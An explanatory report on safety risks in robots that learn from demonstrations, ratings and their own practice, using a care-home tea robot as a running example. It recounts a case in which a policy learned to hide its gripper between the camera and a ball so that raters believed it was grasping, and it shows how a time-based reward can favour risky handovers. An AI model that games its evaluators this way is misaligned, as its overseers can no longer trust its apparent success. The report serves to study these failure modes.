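# Risks of robots that learn, and the conflict between reliability and safety

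## Reliability, robustness, safety and security in a learning robot

A learning robot moves at least partly according to a function that a computer has fitted to data. The data may be recordings of people doing the job, or the robot's own attempts at it. An older robot follows instructions that an engineer wrote in advance. Learning robots are still a minority. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) counts around 5 million industrial robots in use, most of them single-purpose units that spray car bodies or assemble circuit boards, and describes the more versatile kind as still "glitchy". But the newer machines are becoming more common. Makers shipped roughly 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024, and the paper cites a forecast of about 82,000 for 2026.

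The same authors imagine a care home in 2036 where robots walk between the kitchen and the bedrooms with pots of coffee and hand cups to the residents. A simpler version would be a robot that carries hot drinks to residents and makes 10,000 movements a day.

### The parts of the robot

The care-home robot has cameras, encoders that measure the angle of each joint, and touch sensors in its gripper. Their readings go into the policy, the learned function that determines the robot's next action. In many recent robots the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot motions. A low-level controller, usually a conventional program, converts each motion into motor commands and adjusts those commands as new joint readings arrive. The sensors measure the result of the arm's movement, and the cycle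 repeats.

In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) follow this cycle as a robot handles a cup. A camera image shows the cup's shape but leaves its weight and slipperiness uncertain, and a closed gripper may not be holding the cup. If the gripper closes on air, the position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may have been poor, or the motion may have come too late. An engineer who knows only that the robot dropped a cup therefore knows little about which part to fix. Gao and colleagues also distinguish execution from training. During execution, new images change the robot's next action without changing the policy's parameters. Training changes those parameters, and therefore how the robot will later act in the same situation.

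The safety function is a separate part of the control system whose only job is to prevent harm, for example by stopping the arm when a person comes close. It has its own sensor, a logic unit that processes the sensor's signal, and a switch that cuts power to the motor or brakes it. IFA (2017), the occupational-safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, divides a machine's control system into safety-related parts and the rest, which is usually much larger. In the care-home robot, a laser scanner connected directly to the brakes would be a safety function, while the policy and the low-level controller would belong to the rest.

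### Four goals

*Reliability* is the probability that a robot does its specified task under stated conditions for a stated time. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows in *Engineering a Safer World* why the conditions belong in the definition. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. Engineers often express reliability as a mean time between failures. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). A care-home robot that fails on average once in 100 hours has about a 92% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without failing.

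*Robustness* is a robot's ability to keep performing when conditions change or something disturbs it, such as a new rug, an unfamiliar mug or a nudge from a walking frame. A robot may be very reliable in the dry, well-lit corridor described in its specification but have almost no robustness outside those conditions.

*Safety* means keeping the risk of harm to people and property within an accepted limit, whether or not the task gets done. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a full cup of near-boiling tea above someone's lap, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it is. Leveson defines safety more strictly, as the absence of accidents, where an accident is any unplanned and unacceptable loss. The definition with a limit is easier to design for, since no machine that handles hot liquid near people has zero risk, but someone has to set the limit.

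*Security* is protection against people who deliberately try to misuse, alter or disable the robot. Unlike mechanical wear, an intruder looks for the robot's weakest point and comes back after it is repaired.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Leveson argues that a system can cause harm even when none of its parts fail, contrary to what many engineers have assumed. Her first example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated these signals as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the descent engines too early, causing the spacecraft to crash. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, in which parts that all meet their requirements combine into something dangerous, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which a part breaks. More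 reliable legs or software would not have prevented the crash, because both had worked as required.

A whole system, like a single component, can be reliable and still unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. The plant fulfils its mission but violates a constraint on how its owners may pursue it, and a reliability figure that counts only product does not capture the violation. Similarly, the care-home robot could meet its task specification almost perfectly by bringing every cup to the right resident on time, yet endanger residents by swinging the cup across their laps because that is the shortest path.

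A robot can also be safe but unreliable. A care-home robot that sets its tray down and stops whenever anything looks unfamiliar will often deliver tea cold, but it will rarely scald anyone. Leveson's general example is fail-safe design, in which a part may break often provided that it breaks into a harmless condition. Some human operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a prescribed procedure that was wrong for the circumstances, which made them unreliable in the engineer's sense. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, by contrast, operators contributed to the accident by following their training.

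Leveson holds that reliability and safety can conflict as well as differ. In her simplest example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often but does more damage when it bursts, because the pressure inside is higher. Added protection can also cause an accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

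An older tradition in computing groups the same properties in one framework. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. Its attributes include reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment), availability, integrity and maintainability. The paper defines security as the combination of availability, integrity and confidentiality (the absence of unauthorised disclosure).

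The two views are closer than they look. Avižienis and his co-authors count a service as having failed if it departs from its specification or if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. By that definition the Mars Polar Lander as a whole did fail, and much of the disagreement is about whose requirements to measure against. They also concede that some attributes, such as availability and safety, conflict, and that the field has no agreed way to measure dependability as a whole. The designer of the care-home robot faces this conflict when deciding whether it should finish a delivery or stop. A single dependability score would hide that choice, while Leveson's separation of reliability from safety keeps it visible.

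### Fences and failure rates

Factories avoided the problem by keeping people away from the robots. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, point out that engineers only had to show that this isolation worked, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. They could then design the robot for performance alone.

When someone opens the gate to a robot's work area, a switch must signal the drives to stop. If a relay in that circuit sticks open, the motor will not start, which interrupts production but hurts nobody. If the relay sticks closed, the motor keeps running while a person walks in. Only the second failure counts towards the dangerous failure rate, which is how often per hour a safety function fails in a way that leaves people unprotected.

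ISO 13849, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, divides this rate into five bands called performance levels. The right-hand column below converts each band into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
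| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

"Performance level d" thus means that the safety function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. At the least reliable end of this level, one robot in continuous use has slightly under a 1% chance of such a failure in a year, and a fleet of 1,000 would have about nine a year. A failure injures someone only if a person comes within reach of the robot before anyone notices the fault.

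The figure covers the whole chain, so designers add up the failure rates of the sensor, the logic and every drive that has to stop. Brandt (2023), in *The dual aspects of robot safety*, written for the robot maker Universal Robots, says that most industrial robot applications require a total below 10⁻⁶ per hour, including external safety equipment. He also warns against judging a safety function by demonstration videos, because a clip of an arm stopping against a balloon shows how sensitive the function is but not how likely it is to work next month.

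To choose a level, designers assume the safety function is absent and answer three questions about the hazard: whether the injury would be slight or serious (normally irreversible), whether people are exposed rarely or often (as a rule of thumb, more than once every 15 minutes), and whether the person could get out of the way. This method gives level d for an able-bodied worker beside a slow but powerful arm, and level e for a frail resident who cannot leave her chair and whom the care-home robot approaches all day with scalding tea.

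Standards for industrial robots long fixed the required level in advance. Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the older rules required level d for all safety-related control functions and a structure that tolerates any single fault. The 2025 edition of the robot standard, ISO 10218, instead gives each function its own default. The default is still level d for a protective stop, such as one triggered by a light curtain or gate switch, but level c for the emergency stop. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only level b. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the number of required safety functions rose from a few to more than 20, and the committee added cybersecurity requirements.

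Little of this carries over to the care home. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that deals with the robot itself, excludes healthcare robots and service robots, the latter of which are covered by ISO 13482. The task is a larger obstacle, because a robot that hands someone a cup has to come within arm's length. A fence, or a scanner that stops the arm whenever a person is near, would make the delivery impossible. Simple safety functions monitor quantities such as distance, speed and force, which don't distinguish a cup of hot tea above a table from the same cup above a lap. The policy may well have the information to tell them apart, but nobody can calculate a neural network's failure rate by adding up the failure rates of its parts, as they can for a circuit of relays. IFA stresses that a low failure rate is never enough for a performance level, and that designers must also guard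 against systematic faults, the errors in software and specification that are present from the start. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) records that ISO's 2023 revision of that standard included no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

### What a 99% success rate leaves out

Developers of learned policies mostly report a different number, the share of attempts that succeed. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements a day.

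One hundred errors a day is about four an hour, whereas a safety function at performance level d is allowed at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The comparison is rough, because an error in the task is not the same as a loss of protection. Most of the 100 errors may be trivial, such as placing a cup two centimetres off its coaster or needing a second try at a door handle. The success rate does not show how many are trivial. For example, one robot might fail 100 times a day to lift a cup off the kitchen counter, while another makes only ten errors a day, a success rate of 99.9%. The second robot is more dangerous if one of its ten errors tips a cup towards a resident.

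Nor are the successes all harmless. Let N be the number of movements a day and p the success rate. Let h be the share of errors that could hurt someone, and s the share of successful movements that could. The number of hazardous movements a day is then

N(1 − p)h + Nps.

With N = 10,000, p = 0.99, and invented values of 1% for h and 0.1% for s, errors produce one hazardous movement a day and successes produce 9.9. Raising p to 0.999 cuts errors tenfold but lowers the total only from 10.9 to about 10.1. Nearly all the hazardous movements are ones that the developer has scored as correct, such as the swing across the lap. Other values of h and s would give different results, and the developer cannot work out the real values from the success rate alone.

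An engineer could estimate s for a robot with a hand-written program by going through its movements one at a time. A policy that a computer has fitted to recordings has no list of movements to go through, and most of its movements have no written requirement either. For example, nobody specified how high to carry a cup over someone's knees. Leveson observes that there can be no failure without a stated or assumed requirement, because any behaviour would be acceptable. What learning adds to the risk is therefore a separate question from how well the robot has learned its task. Another question is where the four goals conflict, so that an engineer who makes the care-home robot more reliable, more robust or harder to attack also makes it more likely to hurt the person waiting for the tea.

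## What robots pick up when they learn from people

Learning from demonstration means training a policy to reproduce what people did in recorded examples. It suits tasks such as serving tea, because a carer can show how to hand over a cup far more easily than an engineer can write it down. But the recordings include the carer's habits as well as her skill, and they leave out any situation that didn't arise during recording.

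### From recordings to a policy

Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025) notes that most datasets for pretraining, the broad first stage of training a VLA, rely heavily on expert teleoperation. For the care-home robot, an operator might guide the arm through several hundred deliveries while a computer records camera images, joint readings and the operator's commands.

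The computer then turns each recording into pairs of observation and action. The observation consists of the images, the joint readings and the instruction, such as "take the tea to room 12". The action is the motion the operator commanded at that moment. At 20 pairs a second, a two-minute delivery gives 2,400 pairs. Many recent policies predict a short sequence of future motions, called an action chunk, from each observation.

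Training adjusts the policy until its outputs resemble the recorded actions. For n pairs, the learned policy π̂ is

π̂ = arg min over π of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ),

where oᵢ is an observation, aᵢ is the action that the operator took, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the policy's action departs from the operator's. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. The formula has no term for scalds or for the comfort of residents, so any caution in the learned policy has to come from the recorded actions.

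The choice of penalty also matters. Suppose half the operators steer to the left of a walking frame and half to the right. If the penalty ℓ is the squared difference, the best single answer is the average of the two routes, which runs into the frame. Diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action, can produce either route without averaging them.

### Adding video of people

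Teleoperation is slow and needs a robot for every hour of data, so developers increasingly add video of people working. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence did this. People wore cameras on their heads, and sometimes on their wrists too, while they repeated household tasks. Software reconstructed the head camera's movement and the positions of 17 points on each hand. From the palm, middle finger and ring finger, it calculated a position and orientation comparable to those of a robot's gripper. The changes in that position and orientation over the next moments were used as the action. The researchers then trained an existing VLA on equal parts of human and robot data, with the same objective for both.

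The robot was tested on things that appeared only in the human videos. The tidying scores are the share of successful attempts, and the other two measure how many items the robot placed correctly.

| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test home | 25% | 50% |
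| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

These gains required three to five hours of human video per task. They also depended on earlier training with robots. A model with little or no such training gained nothing from the same videos. *EgoVLA* (2025) reports that another model trained on human video cannot control a robot without further training on robot data.

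Larger collections of human video help further. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of human video, then on about 50 hours of human data and four hours of robot data from matching scenes, before teaching it individual tasks. Its average success rate was 54% higher than that of a model without this preparation. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, describes the field as moving towards policies that learn mainly from human video, with a small amount of robot data added.

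The improvement is uneven, however. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) held the robot data fixed and increased the human data a hundredfold. Success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8%. The error in predicting where a real robot's wrist should travel fell by 20.2%, but errors in wrist rotation and finger position showed no consistent decline. The researchers suspect that estimates of hand pose from video are too coarse for small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. For the care-home robot, wrist travel brings the cup to the resident and wrist rotation keeps it level. More human video could therefore increase deliveries without reducing spills per delivery.

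### Errors that compound

The fitting formula averages over the situations in the recordings, which are the ones the demonstrator encountered, but the robot will encounter others. For example, it might grip a cup slightly too low, causing the cup to tilt by a few degrees. If the demonstrator never let a cup tilt that far, no recording contains the right response. The policy still outputs an action, and if that action is poor, the next observation will be even further from the recordings.

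Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, relate the damage from mistakes to the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps and the policy errs with probability ε in situations typical of the demonstrations. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the robot would make about Tε of them. But a mistake at step t may leave the robot in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task, so that every remaining step also goes wrong. Adding up ε(T − t + 1) over all the steps gives up to εT(T + 1)/2 mistakes, which grows with the square of the task's length.

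Ross and colleagues give an upper bound of T²ε on the expected number of mistakes, where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the robot's error rate per step in situations like those it was trained on. If ε is 0.1%, a 100-step task would have 0.1 expected mistakes if mistakes were independent, but the bound allows up to 10. For 200 steps, the figures are 0.2 and 40. The bound describes the worst case, though some problems do show this quadratic growth.

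A robot's total error can grow almost linearly with the length of the task if an expert also labels the right action in states the robot reached by itself, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. An expert could straighten a tilted cup, for example, but could not undo spilling tea in someone's lap. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, asking the expert for these labels does no better than behaviour cloning.

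These results suit settings in which an action is either right or wrong, like a move in a board game. A robot's motions vary continuously, so they never match the demonstrator's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with task length. This can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away, if the learned policy is smooth and has no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise. In the proof, the recordings fit two systems that need different corrections and cannot be told apart from the data. A policy that imitates the expert well enough must destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, the learned policies eventually strayed further than a controller that did nothing.

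Simchowitz and colleagues built that system to be difficult, and a robot making an ordinary delivery may have far more room for error. They also find that diffusion policies, action chunks and more varied demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially. If the system is unstable, like a humanoid that falls over when its motors do nothing, a better form of policy is not enough, but sufficiently varied demonstrations can still help.

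Action chunks make a robot slower to react to people nearby. In the simulation, the policies carried out four or eight actions in a row without responding to new observations. At 20 actions a second, a robot carrying out eight would move for 0.4 seconds without responding to new camera images. That may make the delivery steadier, but a resident can reach for the cup in that time. A separate safety function could still stop the arm if it detects the hazard.

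### The same result from a different body

Even a robot that stays on course may move quite differently from its teacher. In an experiment by Atkeson and Schaal (1997), a robot learned from a person how to swing a pendulum upright. The robot succeeded, but its hand followed a quite different path from the person's because its hand and grip were different. Eder and colleagues conclude from this experiment that a safety assessment of the demonstration may not hold for the learned movement, and that assessors may need to repeat the assessment. This becomes more likely as the physical difference between teacher and learner increases.

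The argument is persuasive because an assessor judges a particular task, with its speeds, distances and points of contact. A carer can hand a resident a cup by turning her wrist, keeping her elbow at her side. A robot arm with a less flexible wrist may have to lift its elbow and swing it past the resident's face to put the cup in the same place. An assessor who had judged the carer's movement would have had no reason to check the elbow's path.

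More recent work confirms that people and robots move very differently, although it measures success and not safety. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) combined robot demonstrations with 532 videos of people cooking naturally. When the robot data came from only three settings, adding the human video raised average success across six tasks from 12.0% to 41.7%. The gain depended on giving the network separate parts for human and robot motion, since a version that shared those parts reached only 17.5%. The researchers reason that the same object in the same position calls for different motions from a person and a robot, so a fully shared network cannot be right for both.

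Kareer and colleagues needed no such separation. With enough varied robot training, their network came to represent human and robot data in similar ways. However, they had asked people to repeat set tasks in the style of robot demonstrations, whereas the cooks had simply cooked. Neither result removes the need for a new assessment, because a network can represent two movements similarly even when the arms sweep through different spaces. Zheng and colleagues also moved their pretrained model from a hand with 22 joint movements to a robot with three-fingered hands, where human video still raised success by more than 30 percentage points. Although the skill carried over, the new hand would still need its own assessment of how it grips a hot cup.

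### Shortcuts and missing refusals

A demonstrator's shortcut enters the training data like any other action. If carers often pass a cup across a resident's lap because it saves a step, training penalises the policy for taking the longer way round. Each such delivery adds another hazardous movement to the examples that count as successes. The effect on training is the same whether the bad action came from a carer's habit or from an attacker who altered the recordings.

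The shortcut may be more dangerous when the robot takes it than when the carer does. The carer might watch the resident's face, warn her that the tea is hot and feel the cup begin to slip. A recording of images and hand positions captures little of this, so the policy can reproduce the reach without the precautions that made it tolerable.

This danger follows from the fitting objective, and the transfer experiments make it plausible but don't test it directly. In the egg task, the robot learned a sorting rule that appeared only in the human videos, and the same process could pass on an unsafe convention. Li and colleagues also found that human video corrected errors of a few centimetres. On five of their tasks, in settings where the video had clearly helped, the success rate was 82.8% with the video and 29.2% without it. Fine details of movement can therefore pass from people to robots, presumably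 including how high a carer holds a cup and how she grasps it.

Recordings of completed tasks also don't show anyone declining a task. A good carer who finds a resident asleep, or trembling too much to hold a cup, takes the tea away. If the operators recorded only deliveries, the policy has no example of an instruction to deliver tea that it shouldn't follow, so it will probably deliver the tea even to such a resident unless its developers train it to refuse.

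Ordinary data cleaning can widen this gap. Yuan and colleagues began with about 18,000 hours of human video and kept about 1,850. They discarded clips with poor images or hand tracking, and cut the rest into complete actions with a recognisable goal and a visible end. The cleaned clips gave more accurate predictions of robot motion than uncut recordings did, so developers have good reason to prefer them. But an interrupted delivery has no visible end, so cleaning is likely to remove it. This makes the data worse for teaching a robot when to stop, even though they are better for teaching it how to finish.

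### Learning from ratings

People can also teach a robot by judging its behaviour, which helps when they can recognise a good movement but cannot perform it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed an influential version of this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot trying various movements, and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. The policy then improves by reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. Here, the reward is the score predicted by the reward model.

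If the reward model gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. In one set of experiments, raters made 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task, at three to five seconds each, so each task took around an hour of human time or less.

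In one experiment from this work, now a standard warning, raters wanted a simulated gripper to grasp a ball and judged it from a single camera view. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the policy learned to place the gripper between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. From that angle this looked much like a real grasp, and the raters rewarded both. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

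Most raters of a care-home robot would face similar limits. A video doesn't show how hot the tea is or how hard the gripper presses on someone's fingers. A two-second clip of a cup set down near the edge of a table may look fine because the cup falls after the clip ends.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, points out a related weakness in the formula for P, which treats a rater as somewhat random but does not model systematic bias. As a result, the reward model can infer the wrong preferences. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for a 10% chance that a rater chose at random. Random errors tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but more ratings reinforce an error that every rater makes, such as mistaking a hand in front of a ball for a hand around it.

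Ratings still have advantages over a hand-written reward. Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback sometimes produced better results than the task's own reward, and that collecting new ratings during training prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Neither advantage helps when raters cannot see the relevant difference between the behaviors they are rating.

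### Movements that people can predict

Human data also has a safety benefit, because it keeps a robot close to behaviour that people recognise. The fitting objective penalises any departure from what the demonstrators did, so in familiar situations the robot should do roughly what a person would. This matters to someone within arm's reach because, as Eder and colleagues explain, people read purpose into any movement they see and adjust their own movements to match. A person hands over a bowl of hot soup differently from a glass of water, and slows down for a small child. The slowness can itself warn the other person to take care. A robot that has learned from such handovers may give the same warning without an engineer specifying it.

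Eder and colleagues argue this from human psychology and do not measure injuries. They cite research in which robot operators valued transparency and control more than additional autonomy, which supports the general point but does not show that imitation makes a robot transparent. Familiar movement can also mislead people, who tend to assume that a machine that moves adaptively has social abilities like their own. If a robot hands a resident her cup the way a person would, she may expect it to notice that her hand is shaking.

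The benefit is greatest when the robot's body resembles the demonstrator's and its situation resembles the recordings. It weakens when an arm has to take an unfamiliar path, or when errors lead the robot into situations that nobody demonstrated. It weakens further if the robot then practises for a reward, because a reward for delivering tea, for example, does not depend on whether the robot moves in ways that people expect.

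## What robots optimise when they learn from their own experience

A robot that only copies demonstrations can at best match the people who recorded them, and it usually does worse because its errors compound. Practice can remove both limits. The robot attempts the task, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. The robot's improvement therefore depends on what the score measures. If the score ignores how close a hot cup passes to a resident's face, practice may shorten that distance, lengthen it or leave it unchanged.

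### How π*0.6 practises

Physical Intelligence, the company that trained robots on head-camera video, announced a system of this kind in November 2025. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that learns first from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then from demonstrations of one task, and finally from its own attempts at that task. The test robot had two arms on a fixed base and received 50 commands a second.

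In each round of practice, the robot starts by attempting the task, such as making a double espresso. People rate each attempt, and the researchers combine the ratings into a single label, success or failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong. The resulting recording shows how to avoid or recover from the mistake.

The label determines the reward. Every step costs one point, a successful finish costs nothing more, and a failure costs a large fixed penalty. A successful attempt therefore scores minus the number of steps it took. A second neural network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining score from the camera images and the instruction. If a successful finish is 600 steps away, it should predict about −600. (The real network rescales its predictions to between −1 and 0.)

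Training then compares each action with that prediction. The advantage of an action is

A(oₜ, aₜ) = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ),

where oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, r is the reward at each step, V is the value function's prediction and n is the number of steps to look ahead. In words, it is the reward collected over the next n steps, plus the score predicted from there on, minus the score predicted at the start. During practice n was 50, or about one second. Suppose the prediction is −600 before a movement and −500 one second later. The advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If the later prediction is −580, the advantage is −30, and the movement lost time.

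The round ends with training the policy on all the recorded actions, good and bad. Each action has a short text label, which is positive if the action's advantage exceeds a threshold and negative if it doesn't. Human corrections always get a positive label, on the assumption that experts correct well. When the robot goes back to work, its input includes the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that turned out better than predicted.

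The threshold sets how selective this training is. Amin and colleagues usually chose it so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where good demonstrations had produced a successful but slow policy, they raised the threshold until only about 10% counted as positive.

Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, which were folding varied laundry and making espresso. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

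With T-shirts and shorts, the first round of practice raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. This follows from the reward, because once nearly every attempt succeeds, saving time is almost the only way to score higher.

### Shared practice across 96 robots

A single robot gathers experience slowly, so developers have begun to pool attempts from many robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) reported on up to 96 two-armed robots that shared one policy. People first taught the policy through demonstrations and corrections. After that, they supplied no more actions, but they labelled each attempt a success or a failure, monitored safety and reset the scene.

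The method has no value function. When an attempt fails, a program takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end and searches for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. Training then concentrates on what the successful robots did around those moments. When 16 robots packed phones, the success rate was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% without it.

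The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had contributed no practice data.

| Task | Robots practising | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

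Larger fleets generally gave better results, but each robot practised for the same time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment cannot separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of more data. With eight robots, practice lowered the success rate on stool assembly and phone packing, possibly because such a small fleet did not succeed in enough different situations.

Sharing can spread a better grip from one robot to all 96, but it can also spread a dangerous shortcut if the attempt succeeded. Practice raises p, the success rate, but nothing in this method acts directly on s, the share of successful movements that could hurt someone.

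### Two ways to hand over a cup

The following example applies a reward like that of π*0.6 to the care-home robot. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

In a careful handover, the arm goes round the resident's chair, slows down near her and holds on until she has a firm grip. This takes 12 seconds, or 600 steps. In a quick handover, the arm swings across her lap and lets go as soon as her fingers touch the cup. This takes 8 seconds, or 400 steps. If both succeed, they score −600 and −400, so practice makes the robot more likely to use the quick one.

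Suppose the quick handover scalds a resident once in 1,000 attempts, or about once every ten days at 100 handovers a day. A person labels every scald as a failure, which subtracts 2,000 points from the score. The scalds then lower the quick handover's average score by only 2 points, to about −402, the same as a delay of 0.04 seconds per handover.

For the careful handover to score higher, the penalty would have to exceed 200,000 points, or more than an hour of the robot's time. But the reward applies the same penalty to every failure. If raters counted missing the coaster as a failure, a 200,000-point penalty would also justify the robot taking up to 40 seconds longer to avoid a 1% chance of missing it. A developer could instead add a separate penalty for speed, force or closeness to people.

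The example assumes that roughness saves time and rarely causes a failure. Roughness often does cause failures, and then the existing reward discourages it. For instance, an espresso counted as a success only if the robot avoided critical mistakes such as spilling the coffee. Amin and colleagues also showed that practice can remove a specific fault once the label includes it. In one experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up, and every attempt started from a position from which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The same approach should work for a hazard that raters can see and that turns up often enough during practice. A scald that happens once in 1,000 handovers may be too rare, and a near miss that leaves the resident frightened but still holding her cup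 would probably count as a success.

There is also some direct evidence that strong optimisation makes movements rougher. Developers can strengthen the policy's preference for high-advantage actions after training, without changing the reward. Amin and colleagues found that high settings push the robot's motions towards the limits of what it has learned and can make them too aggressive, so they used moderate settings.

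### Learning by trying

A robot that always repeats the same movement never finds out whether another would work better. Reinforcement learning therefore needs some variety, which researchers call exploration. Exploration becomes unsafe when an action with unknown consequences could cause harm. A bad attempt in simulation wastes only computing time, but on a real robot, as Gao and colleagues note, a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. To learn that it can let go of a cup sooner, the care-home robot has to try it, and it will sometimes let go too soon.

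Exploration in π*0.6 was modest. The robot's attempts varied through the randomness already in its policy, and other new solutions came from human corrections. The π*0.6 paper calls this approach naive and says there is plenty of room for better methods. The limitation is useful for safety because it keeps the robot close to movements it already makes.

However, cautious exploration can miss rare harms. Practice for the espresso task consisted of 843 attempts. If a new handover scalds someone once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 43% chance (0.999⁸⁴³) that no one is scalded in 843, in which case the training data would contain no sign of the danger. A large fleet is more likely to reveal it. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day, and that many handovers would cause about ten scalds on average. That might be enough for the policy to learn from, but about ten residents would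 have been hurt.

Developers can avoid this by practising with cold water and no residents, or by moving the riskier practice into simulation. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation, partly because collecting more real demonstrations of difficult situations is costly and may be unsafe. Its system identifies what went wrong from a video of a failed attempt, then rebuilds the objects and their positions in a simulator. The policy practises there on many variations of the scene before returning to the real robot. Across four tasks, it succeeded 93.75% of the time in familiar conditions and 90% in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar conditions, its success rate was 18.75 percentage points higher than that of a policy given new demonstrations of the difficult cases.

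The reconstructed scenes contain a tabletop and the objects on it. A care-home version would also have to simulate how a frail person reaches for a cup, tires or pulls away, which is much harder to reconstruct from a video. If the simulated resident always takes the cup firmly, the robot could learn to let go too early, because doing so would never cause a spill in the simulation.

### When a model judges success

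People labelled the attempts in both π*0.6 and the 96-robot study. To save that labour, developers increasingly use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text. The model receives the robot's instruction and a recording of the attempt, and labels the attempt as a success or failure. Developers often treat this label as correct, including when they use it as a reward.

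*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges in September 2026 on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly. The best judge scored 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

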